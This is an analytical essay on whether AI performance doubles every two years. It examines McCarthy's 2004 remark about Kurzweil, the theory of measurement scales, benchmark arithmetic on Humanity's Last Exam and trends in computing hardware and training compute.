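# Does AI performance double every two years? Kurzweil's claim, McCarthy's denial and how to test it

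## What did Kurzweil claim, and what did McCarthy deny?

For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In a lecture at Stanford University on 23 March 2004, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), asked whether AI has a similar law. It seemed to McCarthy that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes books about the future of technology, believed AI performance doubles every two years, but McCarthy's own answer was "No."

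The two-year figure is McCarthy's paraphrase of Kurzweil. Kurzweil published doubling times for computing power, brain scanning, programmer productivity and much else, but most of them are not two years. Anyone can test the two-year claim as McCarthy worded it, regardless of who first made it. Establishing what Kurzweil committed himself to in print is a separate task that takes some research.

McCarthy came to AI from mathematics. Sinderson (2004) forwarded the lecture announcement, *Towards Human-level AI*, to a mailing list with a short biography of him. According to the biography, he earned a doctorate from Princeton in 1951, became a professor at Stanford in 1962, directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for fifteen years, and won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in 1971. He created the programming language Lisp and spent most of his career on logical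 AI, which writes facts about the world in mathematical logic so that a program can reason from them.

Kurzweil made his name by leading the development of the first software that could read print in any typeface, a reading machine for blind people and early commercial speech recognition. The wider public knows him for predicting that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the "Singularity", a change too fast and deep for people at their present level of intelligence to comprehend, will come around 2045. He kept to both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

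### Moore's law and the doubling time

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first made it in 1965 with a doubling period of one year, which he changed to two in 1975. It describes what manufacturers achieved and doesn't follow from a law of physics. People quote it loosely. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil wrote that Moore gave a period of 24 months in the 1960s and 18 months a decade later. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) dated the 24-month figure to the mid-1970s, which fits the history better. A comparison with "Moore's law" is therefore clear only if the speaker says what doubles and how often.

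A quantity grows exponentially when equal stretches of time multiply it by equal factors. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If a quantity doubles every T years, then after t years it has doubled t/T times, and the ratio of its final to its initial value is 2 raised to the power t/T. Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = t · ln 2 / ln(final / initial)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In *Turing's Prophecy* Kurzweil wrote that a given sum bought 16,000 times as much computer memory as it had twenty years before. The formula turns this into 20 × 0.693 / 9.68, or 1.43 years: one doubling every 17 months. (The formula uses only two points. It will return a doubling time for any quantity that has grown, including one that grew in a straight line or in a single jump, so a doubling time on its own is no evidence of exponential growth.)

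If AI performance doubled every two years, it would grow 41% a year, since 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2. In ten years it would double five times, to 32 times its starting level. Early December 2026 is 22.7 years after McCarthy's lecture, long enough for a little over eleven doublings. If the two-year claim is right, AI performance, however it is defined, should now be about 2,600 times what it was when he spoke.

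### The slide of March 2004

McCarthy's lecture, "Towards human-level AI", was part of a Stanford Computer Forum series for emeritus professors. He used "human-level AI" to mean a system that can do what people can do intellectually. In the abstract, he conceded that progress had been slow, "though there has been important progress", and complained that the slowness had led many researchers to redefine the field to leave the hard parts to humans.

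The slides of McCarthy (2004) survive in a copy on the website of SWI-Prolog, a free version of the logic programming language Prolog. The copy includes a few remarks labelled "web version note", so someone, presumably McCarthy, edited it for readers afterwards, and it is not a transcript of the talk. Nearly all of it concerns logic and common sense. The remark about Kurzweil takes up a few short lines near the start.

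McCarthy opened by asking whether we will ever reach human-level AI, and answered "Sure." He then asked whether there is a "Moore's law" for AI, wrote that "Ray Kurzweil seems to say AI performance doubles every two years," and answered "No." His estimate for when human-level AI will arrive was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also asked whether more of the same would get us there, and gave three examples: the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more axioms in CYC (a large hand-built store of common-sense facts), and bigger neural nets (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units). He again answered "No," and added that the field most likely needs fundamental new ideas.

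McCarthy's first "No" is ambiguous because it follows both the question about a Moore's law and the sentence about Kurzweil, and could answer either. On a narrow reading, he rejected only the rate: performance does not double every two years, though it might double every year or every five. On a broad reading, he rejected the idea that AI progress follows any regular law. The next lines favour the broad reading, because someone who says five years or five hundred probably doesn't have a slower schedule in mind. The difference affects how data could settle the dispute. If AI performance, properly measured, had doubled every nine months without fail since 2004, the two-year claim would be false, and McCarthy's denial would be true on the narrow reading but false on the broad one.

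McCarthy wrote about a 1,000-fold increase in computer speed as something on its way, but he doubted that it would be enough. Such an increase is ten doublings, which take twenty years at the two-year pace and ten if speed doubles yearly.

McCarthy repeated this position in later writing, without the remark about doubling. In *From here to human-level AI* (McCarthy, 2007), he reused part of the lecture's abstract and kept the range of five to five hundred years, adding that he would be inclined to bet on the present century. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a question-and-answer piece for laymen, he wrote that nobody can predict the date of human-level AI because it requires new fundamental ideas.

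### The exchange on Edge

McCarthy and Kurzweil had already clashed in public two years before the lecture, on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes conversations with scientists. In an interview there, *The Singularity* (Kurzweil 2001), Kurzweil set out what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. (The interview page is dated 24 March 2001, the replies 25 March 2002.) He pointed out that the designers of the first computers drew them with pen on paper, while their successors use computers to lay out far more complex machines in a couple of days. He expected this process to produce machine intelligence comparable to human intelligence within thirty years.

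Edge printed two replies together in *The Singularity* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002). The journalist Forrest Sawyer thought that talk of humanity's "destiny" to grow more intelligent was closer to religious dogma than to biology. McCarthy agreed that human-level AI will come and will revolutionise society. He did not mention a doubling time, but he objected to predicting a date for human-level AI because it requires conceptual advances that nobody can schedule. He again gave a range of five to five hundred years, though he doubted it would take the full five hundred. He was disappointed that Kurzweil made "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems himself.

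McCarthy's last point was that Kurzweil was simply wrong to believe progress was speeding up, at least for progress that affects how people live, which McCarthy thought was faster in the 19th century than in the 20th. At the start of the 19th century, crossing from the American states to the Pacific took the Lewis and Clark expedition, but by 1869 there was a railway. News that had travelled by ship went by telegraph from the 1840s and under the Atlantic by 1870. Anaesthesia arrived in the 1840s, the germ theory of disease around 1860, and electric light in the home, cars and refrigerators in the 1890s. McCarthy granted that the 20th century's mass air travel, antibiotics, contraceptive pill, television, nuclear energy, computers and internet were important, but thought their effects were somewhat smaller. As a test, he proposed doing without each century's inventions for a month, and said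 that giving up the 20th century's is much less stressful.

Kurzweil had written the opposite in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he held that the first twenty years of the 20th century saw more advancement than the whole of the 19th. Neither man offered a unit for counting advancement, so their claims can't be directly compared. A person could actually try McCarthy's test, but it favours old inventions because later ones rely on them. Someone who gives up electric power for a month also gives up the computer. The test measures how much people depend on an invention, not how quickly inventions arrived. Even if McCarthy was right about daily life, computing per dollar could still have doubled on schedule, because a machine can become a thousand times cheaper and still change a household less than the first light bulb did.

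Edge lists an answer from Kurzweil to McCarthy beneath the interview. About two weeks after the replies appeared, Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, defended his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He wrote that the power of information technologies doubles every year and the rate of large technical shifts doubles every ten years, but neither figure measures AI performance.

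### Kurzweil's own doubling times

The fullest source for Kurzweil's numbers is *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He calculated the price-performance of 49 well-known calculating machines and computers from across the 20th century. Price-performance is the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys, which he measured in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his line bent upwards because the doubling time had shrunk, from three years between 1910 and 1950, to two years between 1950 and 1966, to one year by the time he wrote.

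So Kurzweil's account of computing per dollar does include a two-year doubling, but in the era of the early mainframes. He also published a formula, fitted to the century's data, in which the doubling time falls to two years in about 1959 and to roughly 14 months by 2004.

In the Edge interview, Kurzweil said that manufacturers put twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Because the transistors also run twice as fast, he said, the chip's computing power quadruples in that time, which is equivalent to doubling every year.

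Kurzweil thought technical progress as a whole was accelerating much more slowly, with its rate doubling about every decade. He concluded that the world would see a century's worth of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years. That total is correct if the rate doubles at once and again after each decade, because ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. If the rate climbs smoothly instead, 25 years yield about 67 years' worth. Kurzweil added that the acceleration was itself growing, which would raise the total. He measured progress in "paradigm shifts", major changes of method such as the arrival of the World Wide Web, which other people could count differently.

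Kurzweil gave another doubling time for software in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who had argued that software was not keeping up with hardware. In Edge's text of the essay, Kurzweil granted that software productivity grows more slowly and estimated that it doubles about every six years. His evidence was that teams of three or four people at his own companies did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. That is a drop from roughly twelve person-years of work to one, and a twelvefold gain over 25 years gives a doubling time of about seven years, close to his estimate. The estimate is for programmers' output, from which we can infer little about how clever their programs are.

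The table sets these figures next to one another, with the growth each would produce if it held from McCarthy's lecture to December 2026.

| What doubles | Kurzweil's doubling time | Growth from March 2004 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, as of about 2001 | 1 year | about 7 million-fold |
| Transistors on a chip | 2 years | about 2,600-fold |
| Software productivity | 6 years | about 14-fold |
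| Rate of technical progress | 10 years | about 5-fold |

Picking the wrong row means misjudging the outcome by a factor of thousands. It is also hard to tell which row AI belongs in, because programs run on hardware that doubles yearly, while the productivity of the people who write them doubles every six years.

Kurzweil was closer to McCarthy than the slide suggests on one point, that faster hardware is not enough. He wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that computing capacity equal to the brain's "will not automatically produce human levels of capability", and called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. In the Edge interview he said that hardware without the right software is just an extremely fast calculator. McCarthy thought much the same about his factor of 1,000. But Kurzweil expected to get the missing ideas by studying the brain, because he thought knowledge of the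 brain also grows exponentially, whereas McCarthy saw no schedule for them.

### The case of speech recognition

Kurzweil offered one worked example of an AI product improving exponentially, from his own field of speech recognition. He wrote in his answer to Lanier that in 1985 a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training by the user and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001 a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech.

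Vocabulary per dollar rose from 0.2 words to 2,000, a factor of 10,000 in sixteen years. The doubling time is 16 × 0.693 / 9.21, or 1.2 years (about 14 months). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives the same example in a table, which dates the last column 2000 and includes a middle column for 1995, when $500 bought 10,000 words. With those dates, the doubling time was 18 months in the first ten years and 9 months in the next five. The prices and vocabularies all differ by exact powers of ten, so they are probably round numbers for typical products, and the apparent acceleration deserves little weight.

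Half of the gain is a fall in price. That need not reflect any advance in AI, because a program that costs almost nothing to copy gets cheaper as soon as more people buy it. Without the price, vocabulary grew a hundredfold, with a doubling time of 2.4 years. Training time fell by a factor of 36, halving about every three years. Vocabulary is also not an obvious measure of quality, because the most common thousand words of English make up most of what people say, and the next 99,000 add less than their number suggests. A buyer would care most about how often the program gets the words right, but Kurzweil's table rates this only as "Poor", "Fair" or "Good", so nobody can compute a doubling time for it.

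### Where the two years came from

A two-year claim about AI would most naturally appear in Kurzweil's two large books on the subject. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil stated the law of accelerating returns for technologies that carry information, "such as computation", and held that their acceleration goes well beyond Moore's law. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a mathematical model of growth in the speed of computation. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, summarized the book's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The summary lists yearly doublings for the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases. On the software for intelligence, AI Impacts found that Kurzweil's argument implies fast development "in some sense", without measuring it in years.

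*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) has the same emphasis. Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which works out at a doubling every 16 or 17 months. When the host of the radio programme Science Friday asked him why his AI forecast had proved better than other people's, he pointed to his graph of computing per dollar. None of these statements of the law gives a doubling time for AI performance.

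One apparent exception is in *Ray Kurzweil*, a machine-made transcript of a 2024 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. It attributes to Kurzweil a sentence saying roughly that the power of AI doubles every few months in some instances, rather than every two years. The words are almost certainly Diamandis's, because the sentence is part of a question about why the Singularity is still so far off, and the next speaker, also labelled Kurzweil, answers it. Kurzweil did claim later in the conversation that software had made the same progress as hardware, a good deal more than he had granted in his answer to Lanier.

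McCarthy most likely carried the slide's two-year figure over from chips. This is an inference, since he gave no source. But he introduced the sentence with a question about Moore's law, and two years was the period Kurzweil gave for transistors in the interview McCarthy had answered. Kurzweil used the figure for chips again in the year of the lecture. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) described chip generations "about two years apart", each with twice as many components, and put the doubling of price-performance at roughly one year. The "seems to" on the slide also suggests that McCarthy was giving an impression and had no particular sentence in mind.

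The impression had some basis. In the Edge interview, Kurzweil put the biological intelligence of the human race at 10^26 calculations per second and called it fixed. He said machine intelligence was a million times smaller but growing exponentially, and would match human intelligence around 2030. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, which over 29 years means one every year and a half. This is the closest Kurzweil came to giving a growth rate for machine intelligence itself. He could imply a rate only because he measured intelligence in that passage in calculations per second, the unit he used for hardware.

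## What would it mean for AI performance to double?

One machine can do twice as many calculations per second as another, but AI performance in general has no such unit. A chess program is judged by the games it wins, a translation program by the quality of its sentences, and a program that takes an exam by its marks. Before asking whether AI performance doubles every two years, we need to know for which of these measures "twice as good" has a meaning.

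### Four kinds of scale

The usual way of settling this question comes from a dispute about measuring loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. One member argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to that of its cause is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise.

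Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four kinds of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. These changes are now usually called permissible transformations. Converting lengths from inches to centimetres only requires multiplying by 2.54, while converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit requires multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32.

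| Scale | Permissible transformation | Example | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap | Numbers of football players | A and B are different |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | A is harder than B |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | A rose twice as much as B |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight, counts | A is twice B |

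If the air warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius reading doubles and the Fahrenheit reading rises by 36%, from 50 to 68. Nothing about the air makes either figure the right one, because the doubling depends on where the Celsius scale puts zero. But a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15 on either scale.

If performance P doubles every T years, the ratio P(t + T) / P(t) equals 2 at every time t. An interval scale permits adding a constant b to all the scores, which changes the ratio to (2P + b) / (P + b). This equals 2 only when b is zero. One can still test whether gains double on an interval scale, because subtracting one score from another cancels the constant, but that is a weaker claim than the one in McCarthy's sentence about Kurzweil.

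An ordinal scale only ranks systems, so any numbers that keep the order are permissible. If each year's best system beats the last, we can assign the best system of year t the number 2^(t/2), and the scores will double every two years. We could also assign numbers that keep the same order but don't double every two years. The two-year claim therefore has no content on an ordinal scale, because its truth depends on which numbers we choose.

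Statisticians have argued about Stevens's four types ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his terms, including the designers of statistical software, overlook the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Much of the argument is about whether the type of a scale should dictate which statistics a researcher may compute. The point about doubling doesn't depend on that argument, because it is algebra. *Basic Measurement Theory* likewise treats the type of a scale as a mathematical matter that doesn't depend on the "whims and fancies" of the experimenter.

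### From 8% to 74.2%

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions written by subject experts, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, with answers that a computer can mark. Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported a best score of 8% for any AI model when they introduced the test in January 2025 (*Humanity's Last Exam*). Twenty-two months later, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, typically web search and a way to run code (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

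With these two scores, the doubling time is

T = 22 × 0.693 / ln(74.2 / 8) = 15.25 / 2.23 = 6.8 months

The same results give a different rate when measured by mistakes. The share of wrong answers fell from 92% to 25.8% in 15.25 months, and 15.25 × ln 2 / ln(92 / 25.8) gives a halving every 8.3 months. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, rose 33-fold, from 8/92, or 0.087, to 74.2/25.8, or 2.88. That is a doubling every 3.0 months.

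| Measure | January 2025 | November 2026 | Pace | Score in November 2027 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 8% | 74.2% | Doubles every 6.8 months | Impossible (over 100%) |
| Error rate | 92% | 25.8% | Halves every 12 months | 87% correct |
| Odds of success | 0.087 | 2.88 | Doubles every 4.4 months | 95% correct |

A journalist could choose any of the three measures and cite the same two sources. The choice matters most for forecasts. If the percentage kept doubling, it would pass 100 in about three months, so it can't continue at that pace. The other two measures can keep doubling indefinitely without reaching a perfect score.

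The comparison is somewhat uneven because Fable 5.2 used tools and the January 2025 model did not. R&D World (2026) lists scores for four models with and without tools. Tools added 5.5 percentage points for Claude Mythos 5, 7.9 for the earlier Mythos Preview, 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If they helped Fable 5.2 about as much, it would have scored between 63% and 69% without them. The doubling times would then change little, to 7.1 to 7.4 months for the percentage and 4.7 to 5.1 months for the odds, but the errors would halve more slowly, every 14 to 17 months.

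A score from the middle of the period helps to tell the curves apart. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) put all reported scores below 30% in September 2025, presumably for models without tools. If errors had halved at a steady pace, the best score by then would have been 34% to 38%, even after the allowance for tools, so errors must have fallen more slowly at first and faster later. Steady doubling of the percentage would give 17% for that month, and steady doubling of the odds would give about 21%. Both are consistent with scores below 30%.

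### Where "twice" has a meaning

As a count of questions, the percentage correct is on a ratio scale, and Fable 5.2 answered about nine times as many correctly as the best model of January 2025. But people care much more about the ability behind the answers than about these 2,500 questions, and a score does little more than rank models by that ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table, based on one Stevens published in 1959, that classifies raw scores as ordinal, like the hardness of minerals.

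Changing the test shows why. Suppose the organisers had added another 2,500 questions so easy that every model got them right. The same models would have scored 54% and 87.1%, and the percentage would double every 32 months instead of every 6.8. The odds would double every 8.7 months, and the error rate would still halve every 12. If the extra questions had been impossible instead, the percentage would still double every 6.8 months, but the error rate would take 36 months to halve.

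The way the organisers chose their questions affects the pace of doubling. They tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This was sensible, since they wanted a test that left room for improvement, but it meant that scores had to start near zero, and a score that starts near zero can double several times quickly. Scores also have a maximum, so the doubling has to stop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, which is time for one doubling at McCarthy's pace.

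Equal gains on a test may not be equal gains in ability either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems, but the score doesn't show whether it became better at mathematics or picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

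The error rate matters to anyone who has to check the output because it determines how often they will find a mistake. If mistakes fall at random, halving the error rate doubles the average distance from one mistake to the next. On Humanity's Last Exam, that distance grew from 1.1 questions to 3.9. Doubling the distance is a real doubling, but it applies only to work that resembles the test.

The odds have a better theory behind them, provided one takes a single question at a time. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together, from who solved what. In its simplest form, the odds that a system with ability θ solves a question of difficulty d are

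odds = e^(θ − d)

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the odds unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and "twice the ability" has no meaning. Elo ratings in chess have the same structure. A gain of 120 points doubles a player's odds against any given opponent, but a player rated 2800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1400.

However, we can write the same model using A = e^θ and D = e^d, so that the odds are A/D. Doubling A then doubles the odds on every question, and A is on a ratio scale. This changes neither the data nor the predictions. If θ rises by the same amount every year, A doubles at regular intervals. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same results show linear or exponential AI progress because one plots θ and the other plots A.

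Most versions used in practice add a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. The odds become e^(a(θ − d)). A statistician can then multiply all the abilities and difficulties by any factor and divide the slopes by the same factor, and the predictions again stay the same. But multiplying the abilities by two halves the doubling time of A, so in this version the doubling time depends on the statistician's choice of unit.

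Human time looks like a much safer measure, since minutes have a true zero and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates an AI system by how long a skilled human needs for software tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI and how long people take to do it. Longer tasks are harder for AI, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the difficulty hardly changes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doubling the task length has a definite meaning, but the gain in ability it represents varies along the scale.

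Money also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that revenue has doubled, after correcting for inflation. But a company can double its revenue by selling the same product to twice as many customers, so revenue needs a lot of interpretation as a measure of AI performance.

Measuring the money or computing needed for a fixed result avoids most of these problems. We can choose a pass mark on a test and find the least money or computing that any system needs to reach it each year. The score then only has to separate passes from failures, which an ordinal scale can do. If someone relabels the scores, the pass mark moves with them, and the same systems pass. The amount of money or computing is on a ratio scale, so a halving remains a halving under every permissible relabelling. The pace may still vary from one pass mark to another, and a fall in the amount needed for last year's results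 doesn't guarantee better results this year.

### Best, cheapest, most useful

"AI performance" can also mean what the best system can do, what a fixed budget buys or how useful the output is. McCarthy had the best system in mind, because human-level AI would count at any price. Kurzweil's speech recognition example was about what a fixed budget buys, since it used vocabulary per dollar.

Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. The model is no cleverer in this mode. Switching it on can therefore more than double performance if that means output per hour, but it halves output per dollar and leaves the model's intelligence unchanged.

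The model with the highest score can cost far more than a user can afford. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2, at its most thorough setting, first among 74 models, with 65 points on an index of combined test results. It was also the most expensive of the 73 models with a cost figure. Each task took 44 minutes on average and cost $26.54. For someone who can spend only a dollar per task, that record is no improvement until the price falls.

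Usefulness is harder still, because it depends on what people want done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but expects that for most everyday purposes it won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a lesser model from the same company. An AI that already writes polite emails can't become much more useful to someone who only wants a polite email. But a system that gets 80% of a tax return right is worth very little to a client who can't tell which 20% is wrong, so a small final improvement may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

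Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between technical capability, its deployment, and the transformation of society. These can be very far apart. In the survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Many people would describe these two events in the same words, but the dates are 69 years apart, which is enough time for more than thirty doublings at a rate of one every two years.

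### Could AI have a Kelvin scale?

A sceptic in 1750 could have made the same complaint about temperature. Thermometers could rank hot and cold things, but their zero points were arbitrary, so "twice as hot" meant nothing. In the middle of the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave the phrase a meaning by basing a temperature scale on the theory of heat engines. An ideal engine takes in heat from a hot body and passes part of it to a cold one. The ratio of the two amounts of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine contains, so we can define the ratio of the temperatures as the ratio of the amounts of heat. At true zero the cold body would receive no heat, and 20 degrees Celsius is 293 degrees above that. Air that warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius therefore becomes 3.5% hotter.

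So the lack of a ratio scale today doesn't prove that AI ability can't have one. It may just mean that the theory is young. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They point out that people had to invent temperature as a quantity and agree on its units, and that nothing in principle stops them from doing the same for cognitive abilities. This is a good reply to the view that the question can never be meaningful, but it doesn't support the doubling times already published. Kelvin's zero replaced the old temperature ratios rather than confirming them, and a ratio scale for AI ability could do the same to those doubling times.

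Experimenters built the loudness scale by asking listeners to judge the ratios between tones, and Stevens thought it should count as a ratio scale. Researchers could take the same shortcut with AI by asking readers to judge when one AI's essay is twice as good as another's. If the answers were consistent, "twice" would have a meaning, but the scale would measure readers' impressions of essays, and there is no obvious way to extend it to proofs or software.

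Early thermometers also mostly agreed about which of two things was hotter, whereas AI tests often disagree about which of two systems is better. Perrier (2025) treats this as a central difficulty in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. To place systems on a single scale, researchers first need a relation "at least as capable as" that holds between any two of them. If A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must also be at least as capable as C. If A is better than B at coding but worse at reading charts, a single scale may not be possible, and researchers would need several.

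Perrier uses Stevens's types of scale to classify existing measures: leaderboard ranks as ordinal, ability scores from item response theory as interval, and training time, energy and the number of a model's adjustable parameters as ratio. All these ratio scales measure what goes into an AI system. Perrier says AI has no general theory of measurement yet, and proposes a programme that would combine physicists' practice of calibrating instruments with psychologists' methods for traits that cannot be observed directly.

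Romero and colleagues go further and build scales, 18 of them, for different kinds of ability and knowledge. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate from test results. With a base of ten, everyone can answer a question at level 0, one person in ten at level 1, and one in a hundred at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they start from school and intelligence tests and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do. Where they could check such estimates against real groups, the errors of the best method were low. They found that current AI systems stand higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other dimensions.

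They describe these as ratio scales, and changing the base does multiply every level by the same constant, as it should. But the rule of thumb in the earlier work they build on is L = log_B(√B / p), which adds half a level to every question. In base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is then at level 2.5 and one that one in ten can answer is at 1.5, rather than 2 and 1, so the harder question is no longer at twice the level of the easier one. By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if it still works after one adds a constant.

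Romero and colleagues set level 0 at what everyone can do. This convention is reasonable for comparing AI with people, and it gives the levels a meaning that raw scores lack. But it is an odd starting point for measuring the growth of AI, because a program that could do everything that every human can do would already be remarkable, and its level would be 0. The scale also has an upper limit. With a base of ten, level 10 means one person in ten billion, and there are only about eight billion people, so a system at level 5 couldn't double its level.

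## Does the computing behind AI double every two years?

Computing is much easier to measure than AI performance, because transistors, arithmetic operations, dollars and watts all have a true zero. But the claim that computing doubles every two years could refer to transistors per chip, computing per dollar, computing per unit of energy, or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Training compute has doubled about every five months, while the other quantities have taken roughly two years to double.

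| What doubles | Period | Doubling time | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | 1971–2000 | 2.0 years | – |
| Transistors on Nvidia's largest chips | 2016–2024 | 2.1 years | – |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 1.4 to 2.3 years |
| Computing per unit of energy, leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 2 years | – |
| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6 months |

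The figure for computing per dollar comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars. This ratio grew by 49% a year. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader, Nvidia. The confidence interval is so wide because the trend is estimated from only three years of data, which include one big change of chip generation.

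A longer series gives a similar result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 102 of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that now do most of the computing in AI. Between 2007 and 2025, the operations per second that a dollar bought grew by 41% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31% for 32-bit numbers, which means they doubled every 2.0 and 2.5 years. The prices are less certain than the speeds, because Nvidia's large customers negotiate privately, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of this calculation.

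Energy efficiency is usually measured in operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.6 years for Nvidia's best chip of each year, using 16-bit numbers and Nvidia's published power ratings.

Growth in training compute is far outside this range. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Total growth since 2020 is about 10,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced about a sevenfold increase. Developers seldom publish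 the training compute of their newest models, so the recent part of this trend relies on outside estimates.

### Tuomi's objection

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi wrote of Moore's law that "It never was valid." His main target was the popular version, in which computing doubles every 18 months, but he also denied that any regular doubling fits the hardware data.

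Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is one doubling every 24.5 months, almost exactly Moore's revised figure. But Tuomi fitted separate trends to different periods and found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 processor in the 1980s, and 54 months across three generations of Pentium chips. Transistor counts then rose very quickly as Intel moved memory onto the processor. One Celeron chip went from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months in 1998, mainly because Intel added on-chip memory. The two-year average is correct, but anyone who used it to predict the next chip would often have been badly wrong.

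The same problem affects newer chips. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and its Blackwell chip of 2024 had 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and the number of transistors per piece doubled every 2.9 years. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, and on a single piece of silicon it has at least slowed.

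Tuomi also questioned how people choose dates for chips on a timeline. The 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but its shipments peaked around 1983. Anyone drawing a graph can use either date, which makes it easy to get the points to fall on a straight line.

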